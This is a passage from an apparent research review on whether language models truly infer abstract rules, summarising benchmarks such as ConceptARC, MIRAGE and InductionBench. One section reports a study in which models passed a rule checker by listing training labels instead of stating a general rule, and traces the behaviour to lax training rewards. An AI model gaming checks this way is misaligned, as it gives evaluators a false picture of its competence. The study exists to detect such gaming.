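Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text can substantially overestimate a model's competence at humanlike abstract reasoning. Their data support this well if it means that a high score doesn't establish such reasoning. A quarter or more of o3's correct grids came with a rule the designers would not accept as evidence that it had grasped the concept.

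The same data are evidence against the stronger claim that the models lack the concepts. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the items, compared with 57% in the single run with Python. So o3 could find the intended rule for many puzzles but did not state it consistently. At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 items, although several people worked on each item.

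The models saw digits while the people saw pictures, and people given a page of numbers might also start sorting and comparing them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested this. They reply that they are rejecting an inference from earlier work, which treated high scores on these same number grids as a sign of humanlike abstraction. That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the unintended rules come from the models or from the format.

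Their results with images help answer this. The table below, again calculated from their breakdown, shows the percentage of o3's fitting rules that were unintended.

| o3's setting | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 28 | 13 |
| Medium effort | 34 | 16 |
| Low effort, with Python | 37 | 21 |
| Medium effort, with Python | 33 | 32 |

When o3 saw pictures instead of numbers, the share fell by about half without Python but barely changed with Python and medium effort. In the latter setting, o3 ran much more code on the images, often using computer vision libraries, which turn a picture back into numbers. One would expect this pattern if the number format caused many of the unintended rules.

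This evidence is not conclusive, because o3 found far fewer fitting rules on images, and the puzzles where it did find them may have had few plausible alternatives to the intended rule. If only correct grids count, as in the human data, 4 of o3's 45 fitting rules from images without Python were unintended, or 9%, compared with 4% for people. With so few cases, it is hard to say whether any gap remains. Giving people the number grids would be the cleanest test, and it would not be expensive.

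The format also affects newer models. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and & and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC. Its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits, and that it may be using numerical shortcuts. An unfamiliar format could also be harder to read, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles when it had no digits to compare.

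They also counted words and found that people's rules more often included terms such as "object" and "square", while the models' rules more often included ones such as "cell", "row" and "value". This is weak evidence about the concepts each used, because a solver who reads a table of digits will naturally describe it in terms of rows and values.

### Newer models and other uses of the same rule

Another way to test competence is to ask for more than one use of a rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, did this with five newer models on the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC. Besides the usual output grid, each model had to

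- write a program for the rule,
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it,
- make up a new pair,
- repair a faulty pair, and
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct output grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. Gemini passed all five other tests on about 58% of them, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. None of the five models passed every test on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand.

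Much of this drop is expected when a solver must pass every test, since one that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues account for this and find that the models did somewhat better than independence would predict, which is expected if some puzzles are harder than others. They also compared five different tests with five repeats of the same test, on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had initially passed in full. GPT-5.4 failed in 25.5% of trials with the varied tests and 20.2% with the repeats. Repetition alone would therefore have revealed most of the failures, and varying the tests added about five percentage points.

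Nobody gave the five tests to ordinary people, so there is no human score to compare with 58%. For the new puzzles, the team checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right output grid.

Rival rules also complicate the test in which models judge new pairs. Some of the faulty pairs were wrong answers that people had given, and these were the hardest for the models to reject. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of them. People often reach a wrong answer through a related reading of the rule. If that reading fits the demonstrations, a model that accepts the pair has found an unintended rule and has not necessarily misunderstood anything. Beger and colleagues make this point and describe the test as measuring adherence to the intended rule.

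The designer also chooses how widely a rule applies. In one original puzzle, every grid is 3 × 3 and each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. An existing program that generates more examples extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This extension is consistent with the demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to guess it. When the researchers scored the models' programs on such broader versions, accuracy fell to about 3%, so they used a generator that stays closer to the originals.

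### ConceptARC-100

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. In November 2026, Mondorf and colleagues released ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. A program builds each puzzle from a layout (what is in the scene), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (what to do to them). The team checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% whose rules were inconsistent or whose examples were ambiguous.

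They tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that others could reproduce the results. The scores therefore don't show how the strongest commercial models would do. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best. The next table compares its accuracy on some of the concepts with first-try results on the original ConceptARC, in per cent.

| Concept | People, original puzzles | o3, original puzzles (text, Python) | Qwen3.5-27B, new puzzles |
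|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 84 | 93 | 83 |
| Extend to boundary | 81 | 90 | 81 |
| Above and below | 69 | 90 | 73 |
| Clean up | 89 | 47 | 59 |
| Same and different | 68 | 83 | 36 |
| Count | 61 | 80 | 33 |

Qwen did well on rules about position and badly on rules that required comparing or counting objects. The contrast with o3 on counting may come from differences between the puzzles as much as between the models. In the original set, the answer is usually a small separate bar, whereas in the new puzzles the count appears as coloured stripes over the input grid.

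In the cleaning-up puzzles, the solver must remove stray cells and reproduce everything else. A model has to write out the entire grid without error, but people could copy the input with a button and then change only the stray cells. This difference in how answers are entered probably explains part of people's 42-point lead over o3, although o3 and the other models also stated many unintended rules for these puzzles.

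Qwen solved at least one of the ten test grids on 93% of the new puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models fail to apply the inferred rule consistently. An unintended rule would also produce this result, since such rules often work on only some grids. Careless execution would too. A solver who always has the right rule but has an independent 10% chance of error on each grid would complete all ten only 35% of the time. Without the models' stated rules, the scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

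One of their experiments does show that more examples help. They trained a very small model (18 million parameters) on the puzzles' demonstrations alone. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three demonstrations per puzzle and 77.4% with 24, which was more than any of the large models got with three. Additional demonstrations rule out rival rules, but they also gave this model eight times as much training data.

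Mondorf and colleagues then examined the models' representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text so far. They recorded these at the end of the third demonstration, when the model has seen everything it needs to infer the rule. They then measured how often the representations of two puzzles with the same label were closer to each other than to that of a puzzle with a different label. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

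In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout, and later layers grouped them mainly by action, such as recolouring, removing or moving. Grouping by action peaked at 73.4%. At that layer, grouping by ConceptARC's concepts was 64.5%, by layout 62.5% and by the selector 57.7%. Grouping by action was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles with similar visual features, so similar-looking grids don't explain the result.

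Gemini's rule for the top and bottom objects correctly removed two objects but selected them in the wrong way. Together with the weak grouping by selector, this could mean that models identify the action in a puzzle better than the objects it applies to. The two results do not establish this, because they come from different models and puzzles, and the finding about representations is only a correlation. Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the representations to see whether the answers would change, so the models may not use this grouping when they solve a puzzle.

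### Seeing a puzzle and finding its rule

When the puzzles are presented as images, grid accuracy instead understates how often the models worked out the intended rule. o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The gap was widest for o3 at low effort without Python, which stated the intended rule for 32% of the items and produced the right grid for 7%.

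Many of these failures were visual errors, such as misjudging the size of a grid, putting an object slightly out of place or mixing up colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's classifiable answers with Python, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. A model can misread a grid by one row and still find the rule, for example that the top and bottom objects disappear. But visual errors also made the rule harder to find, since o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 57% of the items when they were presented as text.

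Bongard problems raise the same question. In these puzzles, which Mikhail Bongard published around 1970, the solver sees two groups of pictures and has to state what distinguishes them, such as large shapes in one group and small shapes in the other. Beger and colleagues cite three studies in which models did poorly on these puzzles, apparently more because of vision than reasoning. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) separates the two by testing whether models can sort the pictures when given the correct rule and whether they can find the rule themselves. A model that can't sort the pictures even when given the rule has a problem other than induction.

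The separation can't be complete, however, because some Bongard problems depend on a feature that nobody would normally look for, such as the narrow "neck" of a shape. A solver who has been told about necks can check each picture for one, but a solver without the hint must first notice that necks matter, which is most of the induction.

Mirror symmetry is a simpler case because a tester can ask about it directly. GPT-4 had trouble with symmetric letters, but it received them as text, so it may not have known the rule or may not have been able to make out the shapes. *SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on generated images, including four tasks on symmetry and repeating patterns. GPT-5 averaged 50.0% on these four, and people averaged 69.9%. It came close to people or beat them when it only had to name the type of mirror symmetry in an image. Two of the other tasks asked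 for the odd one out among four repeating patterns. These are small hidden-rule puzzles, since the solver has to work out which kind of symmetry the other three patterns share. People got only 48.4% right when the patterns were friezes (strips that repeat in one direction), often because they went by first impressions. GPT-5's 50.0% average mixes these puzzles with tasks that need no induction, so it doesn't show whether the model's main trouble was seeing the symmetry or finding the rule.

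*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a task of judging whether the silhouette of a three-dimensional object built from blocks is symmetric. None of the 16 models tested did clearly better than people. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points between the smallest and largest standard Qwen3.5 models, and having the open-weight models reason before answering made no reliable difference.

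Image encoders, the parts of models that process images, seem to pick up symmetry. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined seven of them using probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The test images consisted of columns, one of which had mirror-symmetric edges. Probes trained to tell figures from background in natural photographs were right only 53% to 57% of the time on these images, while probes trained on the symmetric images were right 67% to 82% of the time. The encoders therefore carried information about symmetry, but not in a form that probes trained on natural photographs could use.

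The clearest evidence that the rest of the model can fail to use such information comes from counting. In the study of block objects, people and models had to report how many blocks of each colour an object contained. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, and the best model 7.2%. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right only 3.0% of the time, yet a probe could recover all the counts for 65.0% of the objects from the image data that reached its language model. Training only the language model, on 800 examples, raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy to 68.6%. The image encoder was unchanged, so it must already have been supplying most of the information the language model needed.

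## Correct answers without a rule, and rules that are not applied

A model can answer new cases correctly without having worked out the rule, for example by reciting the powers of two from memory. It can also fail to apply a rule it has stated correctly. For some ConceptARC puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule and then gave the wrong grid.

### Rules and answers in MIRAGE

MIRAGE, the 2024 test by Li and colleagues, has separate scores for rules and answers. Each hidden rule changes a list of numbers by adding entries together, copying them, swapping them, overwriting them with a constant, or multiplying them by one constant and adding another. The same rule can appear as a change to a list, an everyday story such as a series of trades, a Python function to work out, or a change to a string of letters. The table gives percentage scores for lists of three numbers, with five examples.

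| Model | Lists: correct rule | Lists: correct answer | Stories: correct rule | Stories: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 68 | 32 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 47 | 68 | 29 | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 | 44 | 79 | 35 | 45 |

GPT-4o must have answered at least 27% of the list questions correctly without stating the correct rule, and Claude 3.5 at least 35%, even if every correct rule came with a correct answer.

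Li and colleagues tested whether answers are just easier to guess than rules by altering one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 74% on rules and by 77% on answers. Lucky guesses would not have depended so much on the examples, so blind guessing is unlikely. But a wrong rule can still give the right answer for one input, whereas a stated rule is correct only if it works for every input. For example, given [3, 4, 7], the rule "replace the first two numbers with the last number plus 4" gives [11, 11, 7], which matches the hidden rule [B+C, B+C, C] only because B happens to be 4.

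The same difference may explain another of their findings. When Li and colleagues added examples one at a time, models usually got a fixed test item right before they could state the rule. The researchers conclude that the answers do not depend on a rule, but the same order would appear if models started with a partly correct rule and improved it with each example.

Their comparison of prompts is better evidence. GPT-4o got 76% of the list questions right when it answered directly and 56% when it had to write down a rule and apply it. If its direct answers had come from that same rule, writing the rule down should not have lowered its accuracy much. Accuracy rose to 79% when GPT-4o proposed several rules and refined them against the examples. All these results are from 2024, and Li and colleagues could not test o1, the reasoning model available at the time, because their access was limited.

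### Answering from nearby examples

If models do not always use a rule, they may sometimes adjust the output of a similar example instead. Someone who has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] can guess that [3, 4, 7] becomes something close to [10, 10, 7]. Li and colleagues define the distance between two inputs as the largest difference between corresponding numbers, so [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are 1 apart.

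They then chose the examples by their distance from the test item. In one condition, every number in every example was within 1 of the corresponding number in the test item. In another, every number was more than 1 away, and in a third, each example had both kinds of number. A solver who has the rule should do about equally well in all three, because the rule applies equally at any distance. GPT-4o did not, as its scores (in per cent) with five numbers and five examples show.

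| Examples | Lists | Stories | Code | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers near | 84 | 52 | 84 | 63 |
| Some numbers near | 69 | 35 | 72 | 50 |
| No numbers near | 49 | 23 | 57 | 36 |
| Chosen at random | 66 | 36 | 71 | 46 |

Examples clustered around one point should, if anything, make the general rule harder to infer, so better induction is unlikely to explain why near examples work better.

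Li and colleagues also took items that GPT-4o had answered correctly and tested it on more inputs under the same rule. When the examples were near the original item, accuracy could exceed 90% on inputs within 1 of that item. In one setting, accuracy was only around 50% over the full range of inputs, so GPT-4o had often answered the original item correctly without being able to apply the rule reliably across that range.

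Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o still got all five output numbers right 49% of the time when there were no near numbers to copy. Both models were probably combining several examples, because altering an example lowered accuracy on answers by 66% for Claude 3.5 and 77% for GPT-4o. A model that relied only on the nearest of three examples would lose accuracy mainly when that one was altered, about a third of the time.

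The choice of rules also made similarity unusually useful. Li and colleagues prove that all their rules are continuous, which here means that nearby inputs have nearby outputs. A rule such as "reverse the list if the first number is odd" would be a better test. It leaves [4, 2, 7] unchanged but turns [3, 2, 7] into [7, 2, 3], so a model that relied on the nearest example would often be wrong.

### When only one rule fits

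A model in MIRAGE could also have found a different rule that fitted the examples. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) removed this possibility. Its cases have seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and the label depends on at most four of them, as in "yes if attribute 2 is high and attribute 5 is not low". Models saw 100 or 200 labelled cases, enough to leave only one rule of the permitted kind. The prompt told them whether the conditions combined by "and", by "or" or by a minimum number that had to hold.

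Four open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 predicted the labels of new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues applied the models' stated rules to the same cases and got only 50% to 63% accuracy. The models never named exactly the right attributes and usually listed nearly all of them. Their stated rules gave the wrong label for 32% to 39% of the cases they had predicted correctly. Ambiguous examples can't explain the gap in accuracy between the predictions and the stated rules, although the predictions were also much less accurate than the hidden rule would be.

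The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained it only to state rules, it stated 96% of new rules correctly, but its prediction accuracy fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing. When they trained it on both tasks, it got 97% of the rules and 98% of the predictions right. Learning to state rules from examples therefore did not enable the model to use them to label new cases, possibly because the narrow training damaged its ability to give any other kind of answer.

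In other studies, better rules are correlated with better performance. In the text game by Zheng and colleagues, the rank correlation between the quality of stated rules and efficient play was 0.54 across models and tasks, compared with 0.85 for people. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models that induce more accurate rules from images also answer more accurately. But a stronger model could state better rules and give better answers without using those rules to answer, so these correlations don't contradict what Liu and colleagues found within each model.

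### Labels listed in place of a rule

Models asked to state a rule do not always give one. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, each train labelled eastbound or westbound. The models had to write a short logical rule that covered every eastbound train and no westbound one, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead wrote the equivalent of "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" and so on. Such a list passes a check on the examples but gives no useful answer for any new train.

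Other answers had the form of a rule but also just listed the examples. GPT-5 once listed the named cars of the eastbound trains and wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any of them.

Shortcuts are hard to identify from their wording, so Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, kept colours, lengths and other properties the same, and tested the model's answer again. A rule such as "has a red car" still works after train 0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the check with the original names and fails with the new ones.

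Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. A task counts as solved in this table only if the answer is still correct after the renaming.

| Model | Hardest level solved (%) | Shortcuts at hardest level | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 0 |
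| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiers. The eight models that they classify as trained without it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. The contrast is striking but has some weaknesses. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which group each one belonged in. About half of the Ministral models' answers were not valid logic programs. GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts, and two OLMo-3 models trained with verifiers produced none. OLMo-3.1, which was trained the same way as OLMo-3 32B but for longer, produced 13.

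With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini went from 0 shortcuts to 83. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computing may go into exploiting the checker. It also helped the model find rules, since it solved 44% of the hardest tasks at high effort and 8% at low effort. The models' reasoning was hidden, so we can't tell whether they were trying to fool the checker or fell back on a list when they had found nothing better.

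A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives more direct evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy whenever its answer fitted the original examples, and the other only if its answer also worked after the renaming. With the first reward, the scores on the two checks matched until about step 250. The score on the original examples then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter reward, the gap stayed near zero. This was one run of each kind with a small model, but the runs differed only in the check used for the reward, so training with a lax check can evidently lead a model to list labels.

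Renaming does not catch every answer that fails to generalise. A model could list the eastbound trains by description, for example "a short red car followed by a long blue one, or three green cars". That answer would still be correct after any renaming, and only testing it on new trains would show that it just lists the trains in the examples.

### Plus and quus

A stated rule that generalises can still leave doubt about which rule a solver is following. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument for this in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic asks how they know they have always meant addition by "plus". They might have meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their earlier sums fit both rules.

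The puzzle here is what fact about a person makes it true that they were following one rule and not another, which is different from Goodman's puzzle about green and grue. Nobody doubts that 68 + 57 is 125 if "plus" means addition.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that appealing to the person's existing disposition to answer 125 doesn't remove the doubt, because finite behaviour can't show whether the disposition is for plus or for quus. Kripke also pointed out that people are disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would answer doesn't settle what they should answer by their own rule. His solution was that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which answers count as right. Barman and colleagues note that a speaker remains answerable to that practice, while a model in a test is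 assessed only against a fixed set of judgments.

If the argument holds, it weakens every behavioural test of rule-following, because no finite number of correct sums can establish that a model is adding. Failures are ambiguous too. Few people could add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, but nobody concludes from this that they mean quus by "plus". Barman and colleagues allow for such limits but expect a solver that has the rule to get worse gradually, not suddenly. They therefore tested whether models could form a general rule and keep applying it as the inputs grew.

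### Models that receive the procedure

In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Barman and colleagues told it to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This raised accuracy on short and moderately long sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences became longer. The model did not have to find any rule, so poor induction can't explain the collapse.

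Another test gave models a procedure for addition. At each step, the model had to add the last digits and the carry, write down the result digit, and remove the last digits. It had to record every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers, while Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%.

Some decline is inevitable because longer sums have more digits to get wrong. A solver that gets 90% of five-digit sums right, with the same independent chance of error on every digit, would get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen's 39% is not far below this, so its final answers alone are weak evidence of a collapse. The same calculation predicts about 25% for Llama, which got none right, so its problem was worse than occasional slips on individual digits.

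Only 28 of Qwen's 594 correct sums matched the value given by its written steps. In those steps, it removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but its new carry was right in only 49.4% of steps, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. The result digit was right in 14.2%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it added a zero to the result at every step, ended with a record that amounted to 100,000, and then gave the correct sum, 96,460. Qwen therefore had the procedure but did not carry it out in its written steps, and it found most of its answers in some other way, which a tester who checked only the sums would have missed.

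The procedure still helped Qwen. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen got 39% right when given the procedure, 26% when it answered directly, and 14% when it made its own plan.

Such failures are especially easy to miss on yes-or-no questions. Barman and colleagues gave models explicit tests for geometric properties, such as whether three points lie on a line, and checked the working behind each correct answer. OLMo-2 32B answered 57% of the questions correctly but gave sound working for only 18%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 80% and 69%.

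Their experiments with word problems test writing a rule separately from calculating with it. Given a story about someone who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, a model had to write the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* and then use it in a new story. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of those 191 formulas correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. The errors with these large numbers were mostly in arithmetic, which a calculator would fix.

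Length also makes numbers harder for a model to represent. Barman and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-0.6B on sums of up to 20 digits, then tested it on numbers one or two digits longer, and it got none right. When they added a signal showing which column each digit belonged to, it got 73% right, even though the signal contained no information about carrying. They acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate difficulty representing long numbers from difficulty with the rule.

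These experiments used open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's long reasoning. The results therefore do not show how well a current reasoning model would do, especially one with a calculator. Applying a rule is also not necessarily harder than finding it. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a test that changes the rules of ordinary arithmetic, most models did better when given the rule and no examples than when given 512 examples and no rule.

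### Recognising a strategy and playing it

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested finding a rule and applying it in the same task. A model read the record of a rock-paper-scissors game and had to name each player's strategy from a list. Sixteen of the strategies choose moves at random in fixed proportions, and three react to the opponent's last move by copying it, playing what would have beaten it, or playing what would have lost to it. In a separate experiment, the model also had to write the next 1,000 rounds.

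The records contained enough evidence to solve the task, since a standard statistical method, which picks the strategy that makes the recorded moves most probable, identified every player after 100 rounds. The language models made many mistakes and generally did worse with 1,000 rounds than with 100.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models knew a strategy, apart from whether they could keep following it, by giving them the true history and asking only for the next move. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

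| Model | Next move correct, all games | Next move correct when the model had identified the player |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 52.5% | 66.7% |

So GPT-5 mini correctly identified a player but got that player's next move wrong in three games out of ten, although each reactive strategy takes one step to apply. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely made this mistake when it could reason first. With strategies that depended on the last two rounds, such as playing whatever the opponent had not played in those rounds, it still identified the players well, but the moves it wrote followed the strategy exactly much less often.

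Among 282 strategies that models identified wrongly, 41.8% still had almost the same proportions of moves as the true strategy. For example, someone who copies an opponent who plays rock half the time will also play rock about half the time, so a simulation can match those proportions without any copying. A researcher who used a model to simulate people and compared only the proportions would not notice the error.

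In the last experiment, models continued a random string made up of three different letters, in which the probabilities for each letter depended on up to eight letters before it. Their output fitted the pattern much worse when the probabilities depended on all eight, and giving them the probabilities did not reliably help. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences of eight letters, so following the pattern means looking up the probabilities for the preceding sequence at every step and then choosing a letter at random in those proportions. Most people would fail at this too, and the failure is less informative than the errors with one-step strategies.

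### People, and tests that separate a rule from similarity

In slides about MIRAGE, Li and colleagues write that models, unlike humans, do not depend on abstracting the correct rule. MIRAGE did not test people, and research on human learning suggests this contrast is overstated.

In *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017), participants saw 12 examples of a type of figure and received a perfect rule for recognising it: an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. They then recognised new figures faster if these resembled the examples in ways the rule did not mention, even when they received feedback on every answer. However, similarity seldom changed their answers. They made errors on only 5% to 9% of the figures, whereas going by similarity alone would have produced errors on 50%. In MIRAGE, GPT-4o scored 10 to 17 percentage points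 lower when the near examples were removed than when it saw random ones. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o had to find its rule and the participants did not.

Some people don't find the rule when they have to work it out themselves. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, describe a task in which participants learn to predict one number from another. The true relation is V-shaped, but the training examples all lie near its lowest point. Everyone can learn to predict values within the training range. Outside that range, some people extend the two arms of the V upwards, while others keep giving answers no higher than those they saw in training. Herzog and Goldwater gave people five such learning tasks and found that they were fairly consistent in whether they tended to rely on rules or on remembered examples,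 and that this tendency was unrelated to working memory.

Testing outside the range of the examples therefore separates learners who give the same answers inside it. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) instead tests learners on an object whose two features suggest different labels. Suppose a red circle is a "dax", while a blue square and a blue circle are not. Only colour predicts the label perfectly, so a learner who uses the simplest rule will call a red square a dax. A learner who compares whole objects will be undecided, because the red square shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the blue square.

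*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied this kind of test to language models of that time. The models generalised from examples in a prompt partly by using rules, and smaller models did so less. A model with a billion parameters behaved almost exactly like a learner that compares whole objects. How a model generalises may therefore depend on its size, so a result from one model may not hold for others.

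High accuracy on ordinary new cases is much weaker evidence. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) finds that some models learned logical rules for sorting objects about as well as people, but notes that they might have done so with a complicated function that contains nothing like "and" or "or". The order in which a learner picks things up can also mislead. In simulations with made-up verb data, *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) shows that a learner that only stores examples can look like one that learns abstractions first.

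Even the red square can't rule out every kind of similarity. According to *How do we generalize?* (2021), some psychologists regard following a rule as a special case of judging similarity, in which the learner attends to a single feature. A learner who compares objects only by colour will call the red square a dax, and so will one who follows the rule "red things are daxes". The two would give the same answer for every object, so a researcher could tell them apart only by examining how they arrive at their answers.

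## Harder rules and longer reasoning

Testers can make hidden rules harder in a controlled way by drawing them from a class that mathematicians have already studied. They then know how many rules are possible and which examples are enough to single one out. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules that rewrite strings of letters.

### Three classes of rewriting rule

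Suppose the alphabet has only *a* and *b*, and the rule is "change *b* to *a* if it comes right after *ba*". This turns *bab* into *baa* and leaves *abb* alone. To decide what happens to a letter, a solver must look at that letter and the two before it, so the rule's window size, which Hua and colleagues call *k*, is three.

"Right after *ba*" can mean two things, because the string changes as the solver works through it. Under an input-strictly-local rule, the *ba* must be in the original string. In *babab*, the second and third *b* both follow an original *ba*, so both become *a* and the result is *baaaa*. Under a left-output-strictly-local rule, the output written so far must end in *ba*. The second *b* still becomes *a*, but the output before the last *b* is then *baaa*, so the last *b* stays and the result is *baaab*.

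Rules in the third class, right-output-strictly-local, apply from the end of the string backward, and each letter's output depends on the output letters after it. In all three classes, the benchmark's rules only replace or delete letters, and one task can combine several rules.

### When the examples are sufficient

For an input rule with a window of three, examples of every string of up to three letters cover every case. With the alphabet *a* and *b*, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 such strings, not counting the empty one. Under the example rule, 13 of them stay the same and *bab* becomes *baa*. Since *aab* and *bbb* don't change, the solver can tell that the condition requires both the first *b* and the *a*.

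Hua and colleagues call such a set a characteristic sample, and a known algorithm can recover the rule from it efficiently. But the set is sufficient only if the solver knows the rule's class. The input and left-output versions of the example rule match on all 14 strings and first differ on *babab*. The prompt therefore included the class, the window size and the alphabet.

The minimum set grows from 6 strings for two letters and a window of two to 340 for four letters and a window of four. The main tests gave the models twice the minimum, so up to 680 examples.

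### Scores as the rules grow

Six models from 2024 and early 2025 had to state the shortest list of rules that produced the examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks with input rules for which the stated list fitted every example. Each percentage is based on only ten tasks, so one task changes it by 10 points.

| Window | Letters | o3-mini: 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | GPT-4o: 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules |
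|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Across all alphabets, including the three-letter ones that the table leaves out, o3-mini averaged 96% with a window of two, 86% with three and 43% with four. Its average also fell as rules were added, from 84% with one rule to 76% with two and 64% with three. The size of the alphabet made hardly any difference to o3-mini (72%, 79% and 73%).

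Two rows of the table have the same number of possible windows, since four letters with a window of two give 4² = 16 and two letters with a window of four give 2⁴ = 16. By Hua and colleagues' formula, both allow 560 ways to choose three rules, and their minimum sets are similar in size (20 and 30 strings). But o3-mini fitted the examples in 29 of 30 tasks with the short window and 11 of 30 with the long one. The number of candidate rules therefore can't explain the drop, which probably comes from how far back the model has to look.

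These scores are strict because one wrong rule makes the whole list count as wrong. In the hardest setting in the table, o3-mini found 73% of the correct rules but fitted all the examples in only one in ten tasks. When models missed a rule, they usually missed it completely; otherwise, they tended to make its condition too broad. Occasionally they split one rule into several. For example, a model might replace "*c* becomes *b* after *ab*" with separate rules for *aab*, *bab* and *cab*, which cover every case except a string that begins with *abc*.

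Models did worse with extra examples. Given four or five times the minimum number, they almost never stated rules that fitted, while repeating the minimum set that many times did much less damage. Hua and colleagues conclude that new data confuses the models. But for input rules, the minimum set already contains every string no longer than the window, so the added strings had to be longer and may have been harder to read.

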